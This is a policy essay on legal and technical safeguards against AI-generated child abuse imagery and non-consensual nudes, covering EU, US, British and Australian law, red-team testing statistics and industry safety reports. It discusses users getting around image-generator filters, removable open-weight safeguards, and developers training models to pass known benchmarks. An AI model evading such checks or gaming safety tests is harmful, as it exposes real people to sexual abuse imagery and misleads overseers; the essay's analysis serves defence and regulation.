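The measures work best together. A company could run a separate hosted model that accepts only text prompts and draws only imaginary people who clearly look adult. It could admit only verified adults and keep every result private. Leaving images of children out of the training data would make the model worse at family scenes, but hardly anyone would use an adult service for those. The company would still need to check every generated picture for apparent age, because even the best filter in the experiments by Creţu and colleagues left thousands of images of children in the training data.

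Such a service seems defensible if its age check is much better than the ones described above. The service would also be expensive to build, and a company that decides not to build it isn't treating adults unfairly as long as they have other lawful options.

A ban on pornographic images is easier to justify for a general-purpose chatbot that edits family photos and has millions of teenage users. The chatbot has to accept uploads and be able to draw children, so its provider can't use two of the most useful measures in the table. The ban should still have working exceptions for art and medicine, and the provider should measure how often it wrongly blocks artistic and medical images.

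The case for restriction is strongest for models that anyone can download, because users can remove an age check, an opt-in setting or a block on depicting real people. Leaving explicit images out of the training data is harder to undo, so it makes abuse more difficult for people who lack the skill to retrain the model. It also makes the model less useful to artists who want to create convincing nudes.

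## What safeguards does the law require?

Most large providers refuse more sexual content than the law requires. In the EU, the AI Act now bans certain systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but it does not ban lawful adult content. The Act also describes, in general terms, the safeguards that keep an ordinary image generator legal. The United States, Britain and Australia use other combinations of removal deadlines, criminal offences and duties that increase with risk.

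### What the EU ban covers

The ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July and gave companies until 2 December to adapt. It added two points to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices.

Point (ba), on NCII, covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb), on CSAM, has no exception for consent. Köver (2026) points out in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban also covers synthetic material, so the child does not have to be identifiable or even real. INHOPE, a network of hotlines that remove such material, notes in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that generators can now produce it without starting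 from a photo of any child.

Recital 12 explains the limits of the ban on NCII. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. The table applies Recital 12 to some typical pictures.

| Picture | Covered by the ban on NCII? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic nude of an invented adult | No | It shows no identifiable person |
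| Office photo of a colleague, altered to show her naked | Yes | It exposes her without her consent |
| The same photo, altered to show her in a bikini | No | It reveals no intimate parts |
| Crude cartoon of a naked president | No | It is not realistic |
| Photorealistic sex scene with the president on the moon | Yes | His face and body look real, even if the setting doesn't |
| Existing nude photo with a new background | No | It exposes nothing more than before |
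| Simulated breast surgery that the patient agreed to | No | She gave explicit consent |

Doctors can also use such systems for diagnosis or treatment when a patient is unable to consent, for instance in an emergency.

The most debatable exclusion is the bikini picture. Grok's users edited pictures of many people to show them in swimwear or underwear, and the ban would not cover such pictures of adults. The people shown may still have a claim under data protection law or a national right to their own image.

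Recital 14 defends both prohibitions as proportionate limits on free expression and on the freedom to run a business. It defends the ban on intimate images as narrow. The ban applies only to realistic pictures of identifiable people, only when the system adds nudity or explicitness, and never when the person has consented. If a provider's system has another purpose, its safeguards need only be "reasonable and adequate". This is a convincing defence of what the law forbids, because hardly anyone loses a picture they were entitled to make. But the recital does not discuss the lawful pictures that cautious providers will block in order to comply.

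### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"?

A new paragraph 1a, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), separates systems made for abuse from systems that people might misuse. If a system's intended purpose is to generate the forbidden material, nobody may offer it in the EU. If it has some other purpose, offering it is illegal only when both of these conditions hold:

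1. The system's design, training, abilities or features make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

After the events of last winter, any developer of a realistic photo editor can foresee that people will try to use it to undress others in photos. "Reproducible" is harder to interpret, because the regulation gives no success rate at which an outcome becomes reproducible. A generator that once draws an unexpected nude in response to an innocent prompt does not do so reproducibly, and one that undresses people on request clearly does. It is unclear whether the term covers a generator on which an abusive request succeeds once in 200 attempts, since a persistent user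 can probably get the picture in an evening but not on demand.

Under recital 12, safeguards are reasonable if they suit the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The recital's examples include most of the layers described earlier: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, prompt and output checks, limits on use, detection of abusive accounts, and a way to report problems. Providers have to account for foreseeable attempts to get around these measures, unless the attempts involve significant technical changes to the system.

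How a developer releases a system affects what it must do afterwards. A provider that still controls its system, for example by offering it through a website, may need to follow up on misuse and report it. When someone finds a way around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy", and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. The operator of a hosted model can fix a weakness for every user at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only improve the next version and warn people about the old one.

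The reference to the state of the art means the standard can rise over time. For example, OpenAI's release of a free CSAM classifier in November arguably made it harder for a small provider to justify having none. But a provider that wants to match its competitors often can't find out how good their checks are, because few publish their recall.

The law does not set a minimum recall either. Paragraph 1a requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 also accepts ones that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference matters for large services. Suppose users make a million attempts to undress someone on a large service and 1,000 on a small one, and both have checks with 99% recall. The large service produces 10,000 fake nudes and the small one produces 10. The two services are equally safe if the legal standard concerns the likelihood that an attempt succeeds,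 but the large one has much more to do if the standard concerns how much abuse gets through. A court could read "reasonable for the specific AI system" as requiring more from the large service, though the law does not state this directly.

The law applies the same test to CSAM and NCII, so a general-purpose generator with excellent safeguards is legal to offer even if it occasionally produces CSAM or a fake nude of an adult. The law makes no exceptions for the intention to produce CSAM, but it judges safeguards by what is achievable, even for material this serious, because no safeguard is perfect.

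Official guidance is still incomplete. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's original prohibitions. Providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose and must guard against foreseeable misuse, according to the summary of the guidelines in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the prohibitions mean. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on the day they took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Until it adopts a final version, recital 12 is the main settled explanation of "reasonable and adequate".

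### Users, fines and enforcement

The ban also applies to deployers, the AI Act's term for organisations and professionals who use an AI system. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making forbidden material, not by producing it accidentally or using a badly protected system for lawful work. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate is subject to national criminal law rather than this ban.

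Providers that break the rule face the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, and the lower one is the limit for small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €3.5 billion, while the provider of a nudifier with a turnover of €2 million could pay no more than €140,000. The lower limit protects ordinary start-ups from ruin, but it also benefits the small, single-purpose businesses that the ban most obviously targets. An order to take the system off the market could matter more to those businesses than the fine.

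National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. National authorities handle most of the rest. Germany's national authority is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains.

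On 2 December the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop nudifiers from spreading through their services. This may achieve more than fining nudifier operators outside the EU, who can ignore a regulator but still need to attract customers.

The AI Act's labelling duty, by contrast, applies to harmless generators as well as dangerous ones. Providers have to mark generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format, though a provider that does this could still break the ban. The marks have to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account, and ordinary editing aids are exempt. Providers whose systems were already on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine for large companies is €15 million or 3% of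 turnover, whichever is higher.

### A nudifier, a photo editor and an open-weight model

A nudifier fails the test because its purpose is to undress people. Even if the operator says that it serves only people who want nudes of themselves, recital 12 requires a system made for intimate images to have suitable means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown. A tick-box for the user would hardly meet that requirement.

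*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifiers were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main response to the law seemed to be adding checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent.

The news outlet Indicator tested ten sites, using a photorealistic, AI-generated picture to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress it without asking for payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

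This is strong evidence that the sites don't verify consent, since a synthetic person cannot give any. It doesn't prove that they broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the test picture did not exist. A site could recognise synthetic faces and apply stricter checks to real ones, though nothing suggests that these sites do. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how nudifiers process photos or legal protection for tests with real photos donated for the purpose.

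A general photo editor, such as one that lets customers try on coats by altering an uploaded photo, is harder to judge. Recital 12 mentions try-on applications as lawful if they don't expose intimate parts. But software that can replace a coat with a jacket can probably also replace it with bare skin, so misuse is foreseeable and the company needs safeguards. Refusing requests to undress people, checking every result for nudity and suspending persistent offenders would probably be enough. Customers don't need nude images to choose a coat, so a strict output check would inconvenience them very little.

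The editor does not become illegal because a customer gets around these checks once. Köver notes that people can also get around OpenAI's and Google's blocks. But if the company learns of a reliable way around its checks and doesn't fix it, it is no longer correcting reported misuse, and the editor may be illegal despite its other safeguards.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. If a model will undress people in photos as soon as someone downloads it, the result is foreseeable and requires no technical work, so the developer needs safeguards in the model itself. But suppose the developer removed adult images from the training data and trained the model to resist retraining, and a skilled user then fine-tuned it on thousands of nudes. The fine-tuning probably counts as significant technical modification, in which case the developer is not liable for the result.

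A developer that relies on a removable filter falls between these cases. Users could easily disable the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, and the regulation does not specify whether such a small change is "significant". If it is, a developer could comply by adding a filter that would not stop anyone who wants to misuse the model. Treating the change as not significant would serve the law's purpose better, because developers would have to consider what the model can do without its filter.

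It is also unclear when the ban covers a file of model parameters. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model generally becomes a system only once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. But recital 12 mentions open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to cover at least some of them.

Responsibility is clearer for people who adapt a model. According to Köver, someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model creates a new system and is liable for it. Indicator found that at least two of the nudifiers sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The nudifiers' operators are responsible for what they offer, whatever model they use. Whether Alibaba shares responsibility depends on what the model could do when it was released and what the operators changed.

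### Is the EU ban too broad or too narrow?

The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch supported a ban while the EU was still negotiating the text. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) backed the ban provided that it exempted systems with adequate safeguards and did not hold developers of open models responsible for everything others do with them. They noted that no provider can guarantee its safeguards will never fail. The final text largely follows this advice. It makes liability depend on missing safeguards, does not cover invented people and takes account of how a developer releases a model.

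The EU did not adopt their broader proposal that apps should get consent before creating any content that shows a real person, with exceptions for art and satire. This was sensible because the proposal would make ordinary photo editing impractical.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with AlgorithmWatch and other digital rights groups, is much more critical. The groups accept that the harm is severe but consider the law's concepts of intimacy and sexual content too broad. They fear providers will over-filter sex workers' material, sexual health information, and consensual adult content. They also object that lawmakers rushed the ban through in a package meant to simplify the AI Act, even though the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

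Recital 12 addresses some of these concerns by exempting consensual images, medical uses and pictures of invented people, but providers still have an incentive to over-filter. A provider risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover if it lets too many fake nudes through, but no penalty under these provisions if it blocks a breastfeeding guide. A company that cares only about its own costs will therefore set a lower threshold for blocking than is best for everyone. The Commission could reduce this effect by stating in its final guidelines that providers should measure over-refusal as well as recall.

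EDRi also argues that focusing on body parts and identifiability misses the real issue of consent. The bikini example supports this point, but it suggests that the ban is too narrow. A rule based on consent alone would protect the woman in that picture, but it would need a much clearer definition of a sexual image, because almost nobody thinks that changing the colour of a stranger's coat should be illegal.

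Another gap, EDRi notes, is that companies in the EU may still develop systems that they can't sell there and offer them elsewhere. Recital 12 confirms that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate such material. That freedom helps researchers who study safeguards, but it also helps companies that offer nudifiers only to customers abroad.

### How American, British and Australian law differ

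The main American federal law in this area, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI forgery. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act does not regulate how developers build image generators. A separate federal law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM they find, but not to search for it, so the scanning that OpenAI and others do exceeds this requirement.

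A removal deadline is easy to understand and does not require anyone to predict misuse. Its main weakness is that it begins only after someone has published the picture and the victim has found it. It may also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures, because two days leave little time to investigate a doubtful complaint.

EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing deepfake pornography, while the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) nevertheless want the EU to do more before such material is published. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The names or portraits of 22 members appeared on "gateway"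 pages, which link directly to a nudifier. A removal deadline could help the eight women, but a gateway page may not contain a fake image to remove. Shultz and colleagues therefore recommend that the ban on nudifiers also cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

Some American states regulate the tools directly, as Minnesota does with the nudification law that xAI is challenging. Others rely on consumer protection law, as Virginia and Oregon do in their cases against xAI. States can act faster than Congress, but a developer that serves the whole country may have to meet different standards in different states.

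Britain combines criminal offences with duties for platforms. In England and Wales, creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is an offence even if nobody shares it. The EU's ban, by contrast, leaves the person who makes the image to national law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences for making or supplying nudification tools. A criminal charge may deter the operator of a single-purpose nudifier more than a fine of 7% of a small turnover, if the police can reach the operator.

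The Online Safety Act also requires British platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it, allowing for their size and capacity. The Act mainly covers content that users share with one another, so it does not apply to every image generator, as the Grok case showed.

Australia links duties to risk most directly. An industry standard in force since December 2024 covers websites, apps and other services that could be used to make or spread the most serious illegal material, including CSAM. Most services must assess their own risk, and those in a higher tier have more duties. The standard puts generators that could produce such material in a separate high-impact category, unless their provider has built in controls that make the risk immaterial. It also covers sites that distribute AI models, which the EU's ban does not address directly.

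The Australian standard gives providers a good reason to invest in safeguards early, because a safer design leads to lighter duties. Its weakness is that companies do much of the initial assessment themselves, which can lead to serious errors, such as xAI's low rating of the risk from sexualised deepfakes. The standard also does less for adult victims of NCII, who rely mainly on a separate scheme that lets Australia's online safety regulator order the removal of an image within 24 hours.

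| Law | Fixed line | Duty that depends on risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No systems intended to make NCII or CSAM | Reasonable and adequate safeguards for other generators |
| US Take It Down Act | No publication of NCII, and removal within 48 hours of a valid request | None for generators |
| British law | No creation of fake intimate images without consent, and no supply of nudification tools | Proportionate measures by platforms |
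| Australian standard and removal scheme | Removal of NCII within 24 hours of an order | Duties that increase with the risk of CSAM and other serious material |

A fixed ban suits nudifiers, because it would harm few lawful users. Duties that depend on risk make more sense for general-purpose generators, because fashion shops, surgeons and abusers can all use the same ability to redraw a body. For the in-house design tool with 50 employees and no uploads, the EU's test would require only modest checks from the provider, and the American removal rule would not apply, because the tool has no public forum. If the provider added photo uploads and a public gallery, the EU would expect stronger safeguards against fake nudes from the start, while the American rule would require the provider to act only after a victim complained.

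## How can a developer show that its safeguards are enough?

EU law requires developers to show that a generator's safeguards work but doesn't specify how well they must work, so each developer has to decide what evidence to collect. For most harms, collecting this evidence mainly takes effort. For CSAM, there is also a legal problem, because in many countries it is a crime for a developer to test directly whether its model can make such images.

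### What a sound demonstration contains

The consumer chatbot from the earlier example lets millions of people edit family photos. Its developer wants to show that users can't make it undress someone in a photo.

The developer should first state the threat and the deployment precisely. For example, it could claim that someone with an ordinary account and no technical skill, who spends an evening trying, will almost never get a nude of a person in an uploaded photo. Tests could disprove this claim, whereas "Our photo editor resists misuse" is too vague to test. The claim doesn't cover other threats, such as a thief who copies the model's parameters. If the developer later adds a public gallery, it needs a new claim and new tests, neither of which xAI produced when it turned Grok into a public reply tool.

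The developer then needs adversarial tests, in which people try hard to get the forbidden picture. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which is roughly $3/n$. It therefore takes about 300 failed attempts to rule out a success rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. A perfect score on a small test means little. OpenAI's Sunburst model showed no unsafe extremist pictures, but if that test had only 39 prompts, as the percentages suggest, the true rate could be as high as 7%. The attempts also have to be varied. Three thousand versions of one crude request say little about a person who learns from each refusal.

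Tests on harmless requests show how often the safeguards block them by mistake. Some of these requests should resemble everyday use, and others should resemble content the safeguards are meant to block, such as a swimwear advert or a picture for breast cancer patients. The developer should report the two sets separately because their error rates can be very different, as they were for GPT-4o's image generator.

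The developer should also break down the results by type of harm and by group of people, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups. For example, a check that catches 98% of fake nudes for nine-tenths of victims and 60% for the rest still catches about 94% on average.

Real users will try things that testers did not, so the developer has to keep measuring after release. Missed violations can be too rare to find by random sampling. If 1 request in 100,000 breaks the rules and the checks catch 95% of those, about 1 request in 2 million ends in a missed violation, and a random sample of 10,000 pictures would have a 0.5% chance of containing one. Reviewers have to look where misses are more likely, such as pictures that the check nearly blocked, accounts with several refusals, and complaints from people shown in the pictures. They can then adjust for the uneven sampling when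 they estimate the total. Staff also see fewer private photos when the sample is small and well chosen.

Finally, the developer should decide in advance what results would make it tighten or loosen the controls. For example, it could suspend all edits to clothing if testers succeed more than once in 1,000 attempts, or if someone reports a method that works repeatedly. It could relax its threshold for beach photos if the check blocks more than 2% of harmless edits and a new test shows that a looser threshold doesn't let more nudes through. If the figures aren't set beforehand, a company that wants to keep a popular feature can call an incident minor. The plan should also cover loosening because restrictions added after a scandal otherwise tend to stay in place.

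The limit of 1 in 1,000 is still a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and testing cannot settle that question. But once the developer publishes the figure, other people can dispute it.

### Why CSAM is harder to test for

Adult volunteers can donate photos for a test of whether a chatbot undresses people. Children can't consent to anything similar, and the law restricts even wholly artificial material. Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, mainly from an American perspective:

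| | See or hold CSAM | Use hashes of known CSAM | Train a model on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Generally no | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exceptions for developers are narrow. In some cases a company may convert CSAM it finds on its own platform into numerical summaries and use those to train a detector.

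The people who know most about a model are therefore not allowed to run the most informative test on it. The police are allowed to, but they may lack the money or the technical knowledge. Hotlines such as NCMEC hold the images and can help others build detectors, but they can't prompt a generator to see what it produces.

Developers rely on substitutes instead, each of which leaves a gap.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can't show |
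|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-ins, such as glasses for nudity | Whether a defence stops a model from combining two things | Whether it also works for children and sexual content |
| Separate tests for adult nudity and for ordinary pictures of children | Whether the model can draw both | How easily it combines them, and whether the output check would notice |
| Hash lists | Whether training data or uploads contain known images | Whether the model can make new ones |
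| Detector tests with a hotline | How many real abuse images the detector recognises | What the generator can produce |

Harmless stand-ins, such as glasses on a child's face, are useful for comparing defences, since a method that can't keep the glasses out of an image is unlikely to block harmful content. Success with glasses is weaker evidence that a method would block sexual content, because glasses are small and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, and nobody knows whether sexual content combines with other concepts more or less easily.

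Separate tests are the most practical option for a general-purpose service. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports Thorn's position that a model able to draw both a child and a naked adult can draw sexual images of children. This assumption is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help a developer whose service allows adult nudity.

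Only work with hotlines provides evidence from real abuse images, but it is slow. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that when a detector performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to handle the material. A detector that recognises old photographs may also do worse on new AI-generated images.

Kale and colleagues point out that even tests of the prompt check alone are limited, because the prompts staff invent may not resemble what offenders type and no public benchmark exists for comparing detectors. They recommend that companies share real examples through trusted programmes. They also suggest examining a model's internal workings without generating any images, but nobody has yet tried this for CSAM.

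### Legal routes to direct testing

Under recital 13 of the EU law that introduced the nudifier ban, the ban on CSAM generators should not prevent activities for which national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning a defence for people who handle such material with legal authority. The recital's examples include adversarial testing to check whether a system complies with the ban. This removes a possible conflict with the AI Act, but a developer still needs a defence under the criminal law of the country where it works.

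Britain is setting up a scheme that lets ministers authorise testers under the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the government extended the plan beyond CSAM to cover extreme pornography and NCII. He argues that without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail.

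The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but testers have no defence until ministers use their power under this part of it to make regulations that provide one. The new offence also needs a separate order to take effect, and in August the official text still listed it as not in force.

If only developers are authorised to test, they will learn more about their models, but the public will still depend on what they choose to report. Testing by the IWF would be more independent.

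American developers have the least legal protection when they test whether a model can generate CSAM. Mithani reported in September 2025 that no federal law protected companies or researchers who do this. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law, but a tester there could still face federal charges. The same would be true under the kind of state-level exemption that OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* requests.

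The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, which would give immunity to testers who meet set conditions. She repeated the call after the Grok scandal (Stanford HAI, *Riana Pfefferkorn*). It would be quicker for the Justice Department to promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for people who look for security flaws in good faith, or for the president to issue an executive order. But a later administration could withdraw either, and private agreements with individual companies would leave out most developers.

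The main danger of a safe harbour is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, though an offender could found a company. Requiring testers to register beforehand and destroy the images afterwards would probably be a better safeguard. Testing can also harm people, because a model trained on real abuse images might reproduce a victim's face. A safe harbour is therefore easiest to justify for a small number of supervised testers who generate abuse images only when the substitutes leave an important question open.

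### What voluntary commitments have achieved

In April 2024, ten companies agreed to the Safety by Design principles drawn up with Thorn and All Tech Is Human: Amazon, Anthropic, CivitAI, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Thorn, 2024). Invoke, which runs an image-generation platform, joined in July. Thorn's list does not include xAI, which develops Grok, or Alibaba, which develops the Wan video models.

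The nine principles cover development, release and maintenance. Among other things, companies promise to remove CSAM from training data, test their models as far as the law allows, assess models before hosting them, keep nudifiers off their platforms, and publish their progress.

Three of the companies reported every three months. Portnoff (2025), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, counted how many of the nine principles each had fulfilled by January 2025:

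| Company | No gap found | Some progress | Not started | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivitAI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Invoke | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Metaphysic | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Some of the gaps were serious. CivitAI was not checking whether newly uploaded models could generate CSAM, and it had not added protections to every version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 it offered. Invoke did not compare uploaded images with known CSAM and had no automated check on generated images.

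Metaphysic had not begun regular adversarial testing either, but this gap matters less. Its models made video for film studios, only its own staff could use them, and people reviewed every input and output. A company with so little exposure to misuse can reasonably test less than a public service. Portnoff still counted the missing tests as a gap because Metaphysic had promised to test.

CivitAI reported detecting 252,511 prompts that broke its rules on child abuse material, or 0.027% of all requests. This is a rare example of a rate from real use, though it excludes prompts the filter missed. CivitAI also displayed about 1.26 million warnings, five times the number of violating prompts, because it warns users before it has fully judged their intent. Some of those warnings probably went to people who had asked for nothing wrong, but CivitAI does not report how many.

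Other figures are harder to interpret. CivitAI says its output detectors are 75–80% accurate, but that figure doesn't separate missed abuse from false alarms. A filter that never flagged anything would be right more than 99.9% of the time on a service where only 0.027% of requests break the rules. Invoke said it knew of no abusive prompt that its filter had missed, but it had little chance of discovering one because it had no automated check on finished pictures.

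*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covered all eleven companies for the year to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, link to reports they had already published, or both. Thorn looked for unfulfilled promises only at companies that agreed to this, and it did not audit the answers.

The level of detail varied widely. Google said it had written more than 19,000 adversarial prompts about child safety and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, but its entry on testing does not give the share that broke the rules. OpenAI described a "multi-layered approach" to testing without any figures. Mistral, which gets its image generation from another company, declined to say how well its filters work, but reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM and other exploitative images of children. According to a footnote, this refers to a nudity filter, which can miss sexualised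 pictures of clothed children.

The principles have helped somewhat by giving Thorn a list of promises it could use to identify gaps, and the smaller companies admitted to several. But the reports can't show that any company's safeguards are enough, because they mostly record whether a measure exists and rarely how well it works.

These cases also partly support an objection that Kale and colleagues discuss, that child safety mainly needs companies to apply existing methods more consistently, not new research. Invoke could have scanned uploads with technology that other companies already used. But CivitAI said there was no automated way to assess all the models it hosted, and more diligence alone would not have solved that problem.

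### What public safety reports leave out

The safety reports discussed earlier have much the same gaps. The checklist below shows what a reader would need and often can't find.

| Often missing | Possible reason for withholding it | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on harmless requests | Embarrassment | Blocking rates by subject, for everyday and borderline requests |
| Test prompts | Abusers could copy them | Harmless prompts in full, with harmful ones shared only with vetted evaluators |
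| Rates in real traffic | Users' privacy, and the difficulty of counting misses | An estimated range and the sampling method |
| Results by group | Too few examples of some groups | Results with margins of error |
| Outside replication | Legal risk and trade secrets | Results from an evaluator who chose the prompts |

Developers sometimes fill these gaps. OpenAI published results on harmless requests for Sora 2 but not for ChatGPT Images 2.0. It also published results by racial group for its CSAM classifier. Outsiders such as Chu and colleagues have tested finished products, but that is different from repeating a developer's own test to check the published figures.

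Some secrecy is justified. Kale and colleagues note that offenders work together to get around safeguards, while developers usually describe their defences only in general terms. CivitAI worries that detailed safety information about the models it hosts could help abusers find the least protected ones. Mithani suggests that companies may also keep quiet about CSAM testing because they fear prosecution.

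These reasons apply to prompts that get past a filter and to the filter's exact rules, but not to errors on harmless requests. An offender learns almost nothing from how often a service blocks breastfeeding guides, so this is the easiest gap to close.

Companies also fear that readers will misunderstand the numbers. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a rise in harmful outputs during testing may only mean that a company tested more widely. Publishing less does not solve this problem, but a company can help readers interpret the results by repeating a fixed set of prompts on every version of its model, reporting new kinds of attack separately, and stating how many attempts it made.

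Comparing companies would require them all to take the same test. The *SAFE AI Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set benchmarks for preventing synthetic CSAM and NCII and start a testing programme within 180 days. Developers would have an incentive to train their models to pass a known benchmark without making them safer in general. The bill would partly address this by requiring NIST to update the benchmarks as technology and ways around safeguards change. Evaluators could also keep some prompts secret.
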